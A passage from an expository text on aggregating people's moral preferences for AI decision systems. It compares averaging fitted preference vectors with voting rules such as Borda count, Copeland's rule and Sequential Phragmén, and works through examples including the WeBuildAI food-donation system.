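The summary model selects the centre. According to Theorem 4.1, the centre also wins under plurality, and it does so on the summary model's rankings, with about 37 per cent of first places against 31 per cent for each of the other sites. But on the voters' own rankings, the north and the south have 50 first places each, the centre has practically none, and all three sites tie under Borda count and Copeland's rule. The centre may well be a sensible compromise, and a designer could defend it as the site with the highest average score, but the theorem does not show that these hundred people would have elected it.

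The label "voting-based" in the title of Noothigattu and colleagues' paper therefore needs qualification. So does their description of the system's choice as the outcome that society, as represented by the voters, considers least catastrophic. The theorem applies to an imaginary electorate. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) more exactly describe people as voting on the parameters of a ranking algorithm instead of on outcomes, and they regard averaging vectors as different in kind from averaging votes.

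Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged the approximation and compared the summary model's choices with Borda winners computed from the voters' own models. The two usually matched. In their discussion, they name the single summary model and linear scores as the two most consequential choices in their implementation, and suggest that a mixture of a few models might be more accurate. In the depot case, a mixture of two would preserve both camps' preferences. But Theorem 4.1 wouldn't apply to a mixture, so the designer would again have to choose a voting rule and find an efficient way to compute its result. They leave open whether what looked like a mild gain in accuracy would justify the extra work.

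### How a long vector gains weight

The mean vector is the sum of all the voters' vectors divided by N, the number of voters. Dividing by N changes the sum's length but not its direction, and only the direction determines which option scores highest. Doubling the length of one voter's vector therefore has the same effect on decisions as adding a second voter with the original vector.

The mean profile, which Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred to match, limits this effect. The voter in the earlier car dilemma had a lead of 1.2 for staying on course. The table gives that voter's contribution under each method as the vector gets longer:

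| Voter's vector | Share of the voter's ballot for staying on course (mean profile) | Lead added to the sum of scores (parameter averaging) |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Twice as long | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| Ten times as long | 1.00 | 12 |

Replacing rankings with scores also meant that voters no longer count equally. There is no limit on how much one voter can add to the sum of scores, whereas each voter can contribute at most one full ballot to the mean profile.

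The effect can reverse a majority. Suppose 100 voters each answer the 14 single-feature comparisons from the earlier example. Sixty of them pick the higher option 10 times out of 14, which gives them a fitted weight of 0.57. The other forty pick the lower option 12 times out of 14, for a fitted weight of −1.07. The mean is (60 × 0.57 − 40 × 1.07)/100 = −0.09, so the summary model prefers the lower option, although 60 of the 100 fitted models prefer the higher one.

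There is a case for letting this happen, because raw averaging gives little weight to models that are mostly noise. If consistent answers also came from people who care more, the forty would have a claim to prevail. But Keswani and colleagues' kidney data suggest that raw averaging would also tend to give careful people less influence than those who follow one simple rule. The case is weaker still for voters whose answers a model can fit perfectly, because technical settings determine the length of their vectors. For example, lowering the penalty λ from 1 to 0.01 would double the influence of a voter who picked the higher option all 14 times.

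### Scaling every vector to length one

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors as fitted. Later analyses of their method usually first divide each vector by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Feffer and colleagues allow people to report only vectors of length one, and Baharav and colleagues define each voter's preferences as a point on a sphere of radius one. Both also scale the resulting mean to length one, which leaves every ranking unchanged. However, scaling the vectors before averaging can change the direction of the mean, and therefore the decisions.

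In the example with 100 voters, sixty now have a weight of +1 and forty have −1, so the mean is +0.2 and the majority prevails. Averaging vectors of length one is the same as a majority vote only when there is a single feature. With several features, a voter's contribution still depends on how much the two options differ in the respects that voter cares about. Someone who is nearly indifferent between them adds little to either side, but would count as much as anyone else in a vote.

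Scaling also removes the arbitrary lengths of the parameter vectors for perfectly fitted voters, although their directions remain uncertain. But it gives noisy models more influence. A person who picked the higher option 8 times out of 14 has a fitted weight of 0.18, and coin tosses could easily have produced the same answers. Scaling raises that weight to 1, the same as for someone who always picked the higher option.

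Scaling each vector to length one also makes the mean depend on the units of the features, because a vector's length depends on them. Suppose one voter cares only about a patient's time on the waiting list and another only about life years gained. Their scaled vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the designer measures waiting time in years, a year of waiting offsets one life year in the mean. If the designer measures it in months, a year of waiting counts as 12 and offsets twelve life years. Averaging the raw vectors avoids this problem, because a maximum-likelihood fit without a penalty compensates for a change of units and leaves every score unchanged. Zilberstein and colleagues convert each of their measures to a range from 0 to 1, which removes the dependence on units but makes the result depend on the chosen ranges.

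There is also more than one way to give vectors a common size. A designer can make the Euclidean length equal to 1 or, if all weights are positive, make the weights add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that both describe the same preferences for any one person. But the averages differ. Take one voter who cares only about the first of two features and another who cares equally about both:

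| Scaling | First voter | Second voter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Euclidean length is 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.85, 0.35) |

One unit of the first feature is worth three units of the second under the mean in the upper row, and 2.4 units under the mean in the lower row. An option that gains one unit of the first feature and loses 2.7 of the second is therefore a net gain under the upper mean and a net loss under the lower one. Making the weights add up to 1 favours people with a single concern, because their weight vector then has a Euclidean length of 1, while that of someone who spreads the weights evenly over six features has a length of only 0.41.

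*Policy Aggregation* (2024), which studies how to combine many people's preferences over an AI system's behaviour, strongly favours methods whose result stays the same when someone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, and therefore uses voting rules. Shifts don't affect averaging, since adding a constant to all of a voter's scores cannot change which option comes first. However, multiplying a voter's scores by a positive number can change the result of raw averaging. Scaling the vectors prevents this, but requires the designer to decide what counts as the same size for everyone.

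The choice of scaling also affects which findings apply to a system. Feffer and colleagues' results on minorities are for vectors of length one, as are the results Baharav and colleagues use to support an alternative called the angular mean. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, a minority would get its way more often than those results imply if its vectors were longer than the majority's, and less often if they were shorter.

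## Letting each person's model vote on each decision

Voting doesn't require the individual models' scores to be on a common scale, because the voting rule uses only the ranking each model's scores produce. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the models as virtual voters, which stand in for people who can't be consulted on every decision.

Suppose a charity has to send a food donation to one of three organisations, P, Q or R, and three voters' models give these scores:

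| | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | P, Q, R |
| Second voter | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | P, Q, R |
| Third voter | 1.2 | 3.0 | −4.0 | Q, P, R |
| Sum of scores | 2.8 | 4.4 | −3.7 | |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 | |

Borda count selects P, but parameter averaging selects Q because the third voter's scores are much larger than the others'. If the third voter's vector were a tenth as long, the Borda points would stay the same, but the sums for P and Q would be 1.72 and 1.70, so averaging would select P as well.

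Voting therefore protects the result from arbitrary differences in length, but it gives no extra influence to a voter who really cares more. The designer can also mix different kinds of models, since each only has to supply a ranking.

With a long list of options, Borda count recovers some information about how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. If a voter ranks 200 organisations between P and Q, the higher of the two gets 201 more points than the other, compared with one more point if they are ranked next to each other. This measure is rough, and it depends on which other organisations are on the list.

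### How prediction errors affect the vote

The rankings in virtual democracy are predictions, and some of them will be wrong. Kahng and colleagues therefore looked for voting rules likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the voters' true ones.

They assumed that prediction errors follow the Mallows model. The model measures how far apart two rankings are by the number of pairs of options that they order differently. If a voter's true ranking is r*, the probability that the system predicts the ranking r is

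P(r) = φ^d / Z

where d is the distance between r and r*, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ, so a φ near 0 means almost perfect predictions and a φ near 1 means nearly random ones. Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to a population whose members all have noisy views of one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues gave each voter a separate true ranking, so the noise describes only the system's mistakes about that voter and doesn't treat disagreement between voters as error.

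The model suits the problem because designers test preference models on pairs of options. But to get φ from a test result, they need to know how far apart the tested options are in the voter's ranking. In the food-donation system that motivated the work, the models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. If every comparison were between neighbours in the true ranking, φ would be 0.11. If every comparison were instead between a voter's first and tenth choices, φ would be about 0.71, and the models would order neighbouring options correctly only 58 per cent of the time. Kahng and colleagues proved their main result for any such distance.

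That result, Theorem 1, concerns Borda count. If one option's average Borda score on the true rankings is higher than another's by a large enough margin, Borda count will almost certainly put the two in the same order on the predicted rankings. The probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required margin depends on the models' accuracy and grows only slightly faster than the distance between the tested options.

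The proof relies on large displacements being rare. The probability that an option moves up by s or more places in one voter's predicted ranking is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moving down. Borda count averages these displacements over all voters, so a large error in the average would require many voters' predictions to be wrong in the same direction.

Theorem 2 concerns rules that follow pairwise majorities, such as Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. If the majority's preferences between pairs form a consistent ranking, these rules return that ranking. Kahng and colleagues proved that for any φ, if there are enough voters, some sets of true rankings have large majorities on every pair and yet the predicted rankings will probably produce a different order.

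For example, suppose φ = 0.5 and, of 1,000 voters, 550 have the true ranking A, B, C and 450 have B, C, A. A majority of 55 per cent then prefers A to B. The first group ranks A and B next to each other, so the system predicts their order correctly for only 67 per cent of that group. The second group ranks C between them, which makes their order easier to predict, and the system is right for 76 per cent. On average, 47 per cent of the predicted rankings place A above B. The majority is reversed about 96 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate would make the reversal more likely.

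Borda count selects B both times. On average, an option that should receive 2, 1 or 0 points from a voter receives 1.43, 1.00 or 0.57 from the predicted ranking. The errors shrink all the differences by the same factor, so they don't change which option leads on average:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Borda score, true rankings | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Average Borda score, predicted rankings | 1.04 | 1.19 | 0.76 |

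But Borda count selects B even on the true rankings, although 55 per cent of the voters rank A first. Under Theorem 1, prediction errors are unlikely to change which option Borda count selects, but the theorem doesn't establish that the selection is a good one. A designer who thinks that a majority's first choice should win has a reason to reject the rule however stable it is.

Theorem 1 contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no practical figure for the margin. Kahng and colleagues therefore simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options. When the true rankings clustered around a single order, Borda count made no mistakes for φ up to 0.3. Mistakes became more common with more noise, but their frequency fell quickly as the gap in average Borda score grew. The pattern was the same when some voters were drawn from a group with the opposite order.

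These simulations tested no other voting rule, and Theorem 2 shows only that bad cases exist. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules on simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. When votes were drawn from a Mallows model, which varies them around one central ranking, Copeland's rule and Borda count produced the most robust results and plurality the least. So robustness gives little reason to prefer Borda count to Copeland's rule when voters broadly agree. Robustness matters more when voters belong to camps like those in the example.

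Both theorems also assume that the errors are independent across voters and that φ is the same for everyone. Adding voters would not cancel shared errors. For example, if the designer left out a feature that most people care about, every model would be wrong in similar ways. The hierarchical fits of Kim and colleagues, which use the whole population to fill gaps in one person's answers, could also create shared errors.

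A designer could instead choose the rule from the data. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each candidate rule to both halves, and selecting the rule whose two rankings differ least on average over many splits. They consider only rules that treat all voters and all options alike, because otherwise a rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent. Their method needs no model of the noise. However, it measures how much the result depends on which people took part, not on errors in their models, so a rule could do well even if every model made the same mistake.

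### The food-donation system

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity for a year to build a virtual democracy that would recommend recipients. The main trade-off was between equity, which they defined as giving to recipients with greater need, and efficiency, which they measured by the distance the food travels.

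The study began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were members of the charity's staff, eight worked for recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six represented donors. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions.

In the first session, each participant thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons. In each one, they read about a donation and two possible recipients, and chose which should get the food. The researchers had chosen the features used in the comparisons from earlier interviews with people involved in the charity. These features included travel time, the number of clients, poverty and income in the clients' neighbourhood, access to fresh food, and how recently and how often the organisation had received donations. The researchers fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to each participant's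 answers. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear models were more accurate.

In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to the features, then tested the rules on a few comparisons and revised them. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models. The exercise changed some people's views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter.

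To check the models, Lee and colleagues asked participants to answer 50 new comparisons. Results for 14 of them were as follows:

| Type of model | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to comparisons | 83% | 56% | 94% |
| Written by the participant | 78% | 68% | 92% |

The fitted models' average accuracy is lower than the 90 per cent that Kahng and colleagues used, and the range is wide. The least accurate fitted model did little better than chance, while that participant's own rule predicted 80 per cent of the answers. The assumption that φ is the same for everyone therefore fits this group poorly.

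A researcher then showed each participant graphs of both models, without saying which was which, and went through the comparisons on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted model as the best representation of their thinking, and five chose their own rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it had predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model had predicted 90 per cent, because he trusted a policy built on principles more than his case-by-case choices.

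The final system could use both kinds of model because each only had to produce a ranking. For every donation, each model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients, and the system adds up the Borda points, weighting the four groups differently. Participants discussed the voting rule in a workshop and in interviews before the researchers completed the system, and regarded it as democratic. The calculation took five seconds on average, which would be far too slow for a car with failed brakes but is fast enough for a charity.

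A staff member makes the final decision, choosing one of the twelve highest-ranked organisations. The screen shows each organisation's Borda score as a share of the highest possible score, its average position in each group's rankings, and any features on which it is in the top tenth. The Borda score gives the staff member a rough idea of how widely the participants' models support an organisation, which a summary model's score would not. The researchers still used averaging to explain the system. They scaled the vectors in each group and averaged them, so that participants could compare their own priorities with those of the other groups.

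When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without reducing efficiency. Actual allocations also depend on which recommendation the staff choose and whether a volunteer accepts the trip, so the test does not show how the system would change them. The test also does not isolate the effect of voting. The staff had often chosen for convenience, so any method that consistently gave weight to need, including averaging the same participants' vectors, might have improved on their decisions.

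### Keeping track of who has lost before

Borda count treats every decision separately, so a minority that always disagrees with the majority may lose every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that take past decisions into account. At each decision, or round, a voter approves one or more options. A virtual democracy can generate these approvals by counting each model's highest-scoring options as approved. The usual rule, approval voting, selects the option with the most approvals, so a fixed majority of 51 per cent could win every round.

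To prevent this, they use a condition that protects groups of voters who agree. Suppose a group makes up a share α of the voters, and its members all approve a common option in a share β of the rounds. Then at least a share αβ of all the decisions, apart from rounding, must have the approval of at least one member, who can differ from one decision to the next. For example, if 40 per cent of the voters all approve a common option in half of the rounds, at least 20 per cent of the decisions must have the approval of at least one of them. The condition applies to every such group, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which minorities count.

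A rule called Sequential Phragmén satisfies it. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed the original version in 1894 for electing members of parliament. Each decision adds one unit of load, which the rule divides among the voters who approve the chosen option. The rule selects the option that keeps the highest total load among those voters as low as possible. People who have already won many decisions carry a high load, so the rule is less likely to select their next favourite.

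Suppose three voters always approve option A and two others always approve option B. The table shows the load that each of an option's supporters would carry if that option won:

| Round | Load if A wins | Load if B wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | A |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A (after a tie) |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | B |

After the first round, each of A's three supporters carries a load of 0.33. A second win for A would raise this to 0.67, which is more than each of B's supporters would carry if B won, so B wins the second round. Over five rounds, A wins three times and B twice, in proportion to their support. Approval voting would have selected A all five times.

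A weakness of this condition is that a decision counts towards a group's share even if it pleases only one member. In an example with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters approve the same option every round. Sequential Phragmén never selects that option and alternates between two others, each of which pleases some of the six. Each of the six approves five of the decisions, but a stricter condition would require at least one of them to approve six. Proportional Approval Voting meets the stricter condition by choosing all the decisions together. It maximises a total to which each voter's first approved decision adds 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. But the designer has to know every decision in advance, which isn't the case for a car or a food charity.

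Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data. They considered the data too sparse for accurate individual models, so they fitted a Plackett–Luce model for each of 197 countries and used the countries as voters. For comparison, they fitted one combined model to pooled data, with 100 answers from each country, rather than averaging the countries' parameters. They then generated 100 decisions, each with 100 options on which the countries' models disagreed strongly, and had each country's model approve its favourite.

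The combined model and approval voting chose the same option in 84 per cent of the decisions, which suggests that pooling favoured the most popular view even though every country supplied the same number of answers. Five rules that aim for proportional results, including Sequential Phragmén and Proportional Approval Voting, spread approved decisions much more evenly across the countries and gave more of them to countries near the bottom of the distribution.

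The test favours these rules in one respect, because it measures how evenly approvals are spread, which is roughly what the rules aim for. It also provides little information about minorities within a country, because each country's model pools its residents' answers. The researchers deliberately selected options that caused disagreement. On randomly chosen options, the countries' models tended to approve the same ones, so the choice of method mattered less. The researchers describe the experiment as a starting point for research, not as evidence that such models are ready for use.

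A rule that takes earlier votes into account may also decide two identical cases differently. If A and B in the five-round example were two ways of resolving the same dilemma, the outcome would depend on when the dilemma arose. This may be acceptable for food donations, where taking turns is a familiar way to share. It is harder to defend for a self-driving car, since the people in its path could reasonably object that their lives depended on who had won the previous vote.

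A proportional rule can avoid this dependence on history if it shares influence within a single ranking. Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule (2025) is designed to produce a ranking that agrees with each group on a share of the pairs of options at least equal to the group's share of the voters, apart from rounding. In outline, each group starts with a budget in proportion to its size. The rule fills the ranking from the top, repeatedly choosing the option with the highest Borda score after weighting each voter's points by their remaining budget. After each choice, it reduces the budgets of the chosen option's supporters to account for the pairs that the choice settles.

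Suppose two thirds of the voters rank four options A, B, C, D, and the other third rank them D, C, B, A. Four options form six pairs, so the majority has a budget of four pairs and the minority a budget of two.

| Place | Budgets (majority, minority) | Weighted Borda scores | Option placed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2 | A 12, B 10, C 8, D 6 | A | 3 from the majority |
| 2 | 1, 2 | B 2, C 3, D 4 | D | 2 from the minority |
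| 3 | 1, 0 | B 1, C 0 | B | 1 from the majority |
| 4 | 0, 0 | | C | none |

Placing A first settles three pairs, because A is now above B, C and D. Only the majority wanted this, so all three pairs come out of its budget, leaving one. The minority now has more influence, and its favourite, D, goes second. The final ranking is A, D, B, C, which agrees with the majority on four of the six pairs and with the minority on two. Ordinary Borda count would return A, B, C, D, which agrees with the minority on none.

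The minority gains only if someone uses more than the first option in the ranking. No group has used any of its voting power when the rule fills first place, so that place always goes to the ordinary Borda winner. A charity that goes down the ranking would reach the minority's favourite second, but a car that carries out only the first option would act as it would under Borda count.

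## When averaging and voting pick different options

Averaging and voting can pick different options even with only three voters and two options. Suppose an AI system has to choose between option X, which saves one more life but breaks the law, and option Y, which is legal. The designer describes each option by the number of lives it saves and whether it is legal (1) or not (0), so X minus Y is (1, −1).

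Two of the voters have the preference vector (1, 1.5), so they value legality as much as one and a half lives. The third has (4, 2) and values legality as much as half a life. In each voter's model, X's score minus Y's is the weight on lives minus the weight on legality.

| Method | Each of the two voters | Third voter | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | X leads by −0.5 | X leads by 2 | Mean lead 0.33, so X |
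| Averaging vectors of length one | X leads by −0.28 | X leads by 0.45 | Mean lead −0.04, so Y |
| Majority vote by fixed scores | Y | X | 2 to 1, so Y |
| Vote with noisy answers | 31% chance of X | 98% chance of X | 53% for X, so X |

Raw averaging selects X because the third voter's lead of 2 for X outweighs the other two voters' leads of 0.5 each for Y. This result depends on the length of the third voter's vector. If the fit had produced (2, 1) instead of (4, 2), X and Y would tie, and if it had produced a shorter vector in the same direction, Y would win. The third voter would still rank X above Y at any of these lengths.

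Scaling removes the differences in length, which were 4.47 for the third voter and 1.80 for each of the others. The third voter still has the largest lead, at 0.45, because they favour lives over legality by two to one, while the others favour legality over lives by only three to two. But the other two voters have leads of 0.28 each, which together are larger than 0.45.

The majority vote ignores the size of the leads altogether. Two models rank Y first and one ranks X first, so Y wins.

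The last row uses the Thurstone–Mosteller probabilities Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The two voters who prefer Y would sometimes choose X, so each contributes almost a third of a ballot to X, while the third voter contributes nearly a whole ballot. X's expected share is therefore 1.59 of the three ballots, or 53 per cent. As in the mean profile, nobody can contribute more than one ballot. If the two voters who prefer Y had the slightly longer vector (1.4, 2.1), X's expected share would fall to 49 per cent, and no increase in the third voter's consistency could bring it back to half. Raw averaging would still select X, with a mean lead of 0.2.

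With two options, the result of raw averaging depends on the sign of the voters' mean lead, and the result of a majority vote depends on the sign of their median lead. Here the mean is 0.33 and the median is −0.5, so the two methods pick different options. This happens only when the signs differ, typically because a minority has much larger leads than the majority.

Whether X or Y is better for these three people depends on whether the third voter's vector is long because that person cares more about the outcome. The answers alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

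### Five requirements

Social choice theorists usually compare rules by listing requirements and checking which rules always meet them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to linear models learned from people's choices. The table compares averaging with two voting rules, assuming that each voter's model ranks the options by the fixed scores it gives them.

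| Requirement | Raw averaging | Averaging vectors of length one | Borda count | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: if every voter prefers x to z, so does the group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority: an option that most voters prefer to each of the others wins | No | No | Only with two options | Yes |
| Independence: the group's order of x and z depends only on how voters assess x and z | Yes | No | No | No |
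| Consistency across menus: removing losing options doesn't change the winner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rescaling: multiplying one voter's vector by a positive number changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Averaging, Borda count and Copeland's rule all satisfy unanimity, which means they rank x above z whenever every voter's model scores x above z. Under averaging, every voter's lead β·(x − z) is positive, so the mean lead is positive too. Dividing each voter's vector β by its length doesn't change the sign of any lead, so the proof also covers scaled vectors. Under Borda count, x gets at least one more point than z from every voter. Under Copeland's rule, any voter who ranks z above some other option also ranks x above it, so x wins every contest that z wins and also beats z.

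This guarantee applies to the fitted models, so if they misrepresent the voters, the group's choice can still go against what every voter wants. Pooling lacks even this guarantee, since Ge and colleagues proved that a linear model fitted to everyone's comparisons at once can violate unanimity.

**Majority.** Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) list three versions of this requirement in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The strictest requires the group's ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair, as long as those preferences don't form a cycle. A weaker one, used in the table, requires only that an option comes first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. The weakest applies only when more than half of the voters have the same first choice.

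With two options the three versions are equivalent, and raw averaging fails them all in the example with X and Y. Scaling the vectors to length one gives the majority's choice in that example, but not always. If two voters had the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a third had (1, 0), X's leads over Y would be −0.2, −0.2 and 1, so averaging would select X although two of the three voters prefer Y. Borda count follows the majority between two options, but with three it can fail even the weakest version, as it did in the election where 55 per cent of voters ranked A first and B won.

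Copeland's rule meets all three versions, but a designer who follows the majority in every decision may end up with a policy that makes no sense as a whole. Imagine a food charity that considers how poor a recipient's clients are, how close the recipient is and how long it has waited for a donation. Three voters give these features the weights (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The charity then faces three separate decisions:

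| Choice between two recipients | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit poorer, or one unit closer | Poorer | Closer | Poorer | Poorer |
| One unit closer, or one unit longer wait | Closer | Closer | Longer wait | Closer |
| One unit longer wait, or one unit poorer | Poorer | Longer wait | Longer wait | Longer wait |

Across the three decisions, the charity treats poverty as more important than distance, distance as more important than waiting, and waiting as more important than poverty. This cycle can't occur within a single decision, because each has only two options. No single preference vector could produce all three choices. The summary model, with weights (2, 2, 2), gives the two options equal scores in each decision.

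Because of cases like this, Ge and colleagues require a linear model to reproduce the majority's ranking only when some vector can produce it. They also prove that choosing the vector that best follows the majority doesn't solve the problem, because any rule that returns a single vector and uses only the majority's preference between each pair of options will sometimes violate unanimity.

**Independence.** Raw averaging meets this requirement because the group's lead for x over z is the mean of the voters' leads for x over z, and no other option enters the calculation. Under Borda count, other options can change the result. Suppose three voters rank three recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points against 6 for A. Then a road closure makes C harder to reach, and the two voters' models change their ranking to B, A, C. A now wins with 8 points against 7 for B, even though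 no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Copeland's rule has the same weakness because it counts each option's wins against all the others.

Scaling the vectors also breaks independence, because the weight a voter gives to a feature can affect the choice between two options that are equal on that feature. Suppose the example with X and Y has a third feature, the number of pets saved, and X and Y save equally many. If the two voters who prefer Y give pets a weight of 2 and the third voter gives them none, the two voters' vectors become (1, 1.5, 2). Their length rises from 1.80 to 2.69, so scaling shrinks Y's lead for each of these voters from 0.28 to 0.19. X's mean lead across the group changes from −0.04 to 0.03, so X now wins.

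**Consistency across menus.** Independence concerns a change in the voters' assessments of other options. A related problem arises when the assessments stay the same but the list of options, or menu, gets shorter. The table gives the points behind Noothigattu and colleagues' example of such a reversal, in which half of the voters have the ranking x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v:

| Average Borda points per voter | x | y | u | w | v |
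|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five options | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| After removing u and v | 1 | 1.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

The first group ranks x three places ahead of y, with u and v between them, and the second group ranks y two places ahead of x. Removing u and v changes the winner from x to y because it reduces the first gap to one place and leaves the second at two.

Copeland's rule also switches from x to y. With the full menu, x beats u and v, y beats only w, and x ties with y. Without u and v, y is the only option with a win.

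*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an option's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Adding near-copies of an existing option can therefore change the result. A car's planning software could do this by accident if it listed three slightly different ways of swerving left and only one way of braking.

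Averaging avoids the problem because it calculates each option's score from that option's own features. The rankings in the table would result if the first group had the vector (1, 0), the second group had (0, 1), and the options had the features x = (5, 3), u = (4, 2), v = (3, 1), y = (2, 5) and w = (1, 4). The summary model would then give x a score of 4 and y a score of 3.5, whether or not u and v are on the menu. Averaging loses this protection if the designer measures features relative to the menu, such as each recipient's distance as a share of the longest distance on the list. Removing the most distant recipient would then make distance count for more among the rest.

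**Rescaling.** Only raw averaging fails this requirement, as the third voter's vector showed.

None of the four methods meets all five requirements, and how much each failure matters depends on the application. Inconsistency across menus matters more for a system that faces a new menu every time, such as a self-driving car, than for a charity that chooses from roughly the same list of recipients every day. Sensitivity to rescaling matters most when each voter has answered few questions.

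### Strength of preference and Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out raw averaging, because it covers only rules that receive rankings, and averaging also uses the distances between scores.

In the example with X and Y, shrinking the third voter's vector from (4, 2) to (1.6, 0.8) reduces X's lead in that voter's model from 2 to 0.8 and changes the group's choice from X to Y, although all three voters rank the options as before. A rule of the kind Arrow studied uses only rankings, so it would have to make the same choice both times. Averaging therefore satisfies independence if a voter's assessment of two options means their scores, but not if it means only their order.

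Arrow left scores out on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which it traces to the neoclassical economics of the time. Amartya Sen later argued that a planner who ranks social outcomes may be justified in using more than rankings, including welfare measurements that are comparable between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider such information the most promising way to escape the theorem's negative result. In a 1979 abstract quoted in Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, the economist John Harsanyi showed that the utilitarian method of adding up utilities satisfies all of Arrow's conditions by using information that Arrow's framework doesn't provide.

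This escape has limits even when the information is good. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, concludes that rules that can compare both levels and differences of utility must still be insensitive to a range of distributional issues. For example, leads of −0.5, −0.5 and 2 have the same mean as three leads of 0.33, so averaging treats a decision that two of three people oppose the same as one that all three mildly support.

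For models fitted to pairwise comparisons, the more basic difficulty is that Harsanyi's argument requires utilities that are comparable between people, which the lengths of fitted vectors don't provide. A designer who distrusts the lengths can scale every vector to the same length, but this removes the information about preference strength that allowed averaging to avoid the theorem. Averaging also loses independence, as the example with pets showed. It still differs from voting, because each scaled vector records how its owner trades one feature against another.

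### How often the methods agreed

Counterexamples show that two methods can disagree, but they don't show how often. Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often by comparing the summary model's choices with the Borda count winners.

The researchers began with the same kind of simulated voters they had used to test the fitting step. The voters' vectors were scattered around a common centre, with the same spread in every direction. In each test case, the researchers checked whether Borda count and the summary model chose the same option out of five. Agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as they added voters. It reached 96.2 per cent with three options instead of five, and 94.7 per cent with 20 features instead of ten. The summary model was the mean of the true vectors, so these figures exclude any error from fitting models to people's answers.

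In such a population, vectors are scattered evenly around a centre, so the gap between a voter's scores for any two options follows a bell curve across voters, and its mean and median are equal. With enough voters, averaging and majority vote will therefore almost certainly choose the same option from every pair. The option with the highest average score is then one that a majority prefers to each of its rivals. Borda count can still select a different option when there are more than two, because it also takes account of the size of each majority. In a very large simulated electorate, the remaining disagreements, apart from sampling error, would be cases in which averaging follows the majority and Borda count does not. That would also explain why agreement was higher with three options than with five.

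The other test used the 1.3 million vectors fitted to the Moral Machine data. Over 3,000 test cases, the two methods chose the same option 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options. Agreement declined gradually as the researchers added options, to 95.1 per cent with ten. Random choices would agree half of the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten, so the result with ten options is in some ways more impressive. The test can't show whether the fitted vectors misrepresent the voters, because both methods used the same vectors and would tend to go wrong together.

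For their benchmark, Noothigattu and colleagues applied Borda count to noisy rankings sampled from the mean profile, rather than having each model rank the options by its scores, as Lee and colleagues did for the food charity. A voter with a short vector produces nearly random rankings, which largely cancel out over many draws, so the benchmark gave consistent voters more influence, as raw averaging does.

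In the example with X and Y, this benchmark selects X with 53 per cent of the expected ballots. The test would have counted that as agreement with the summary model, even though two of the three models rank Y first. The 98.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often averaging matches a vote in which every model counts equally. It does suggest that unusually long vectors rarely decided the outcome, since the benchmark, unlike the average, limits their influence.

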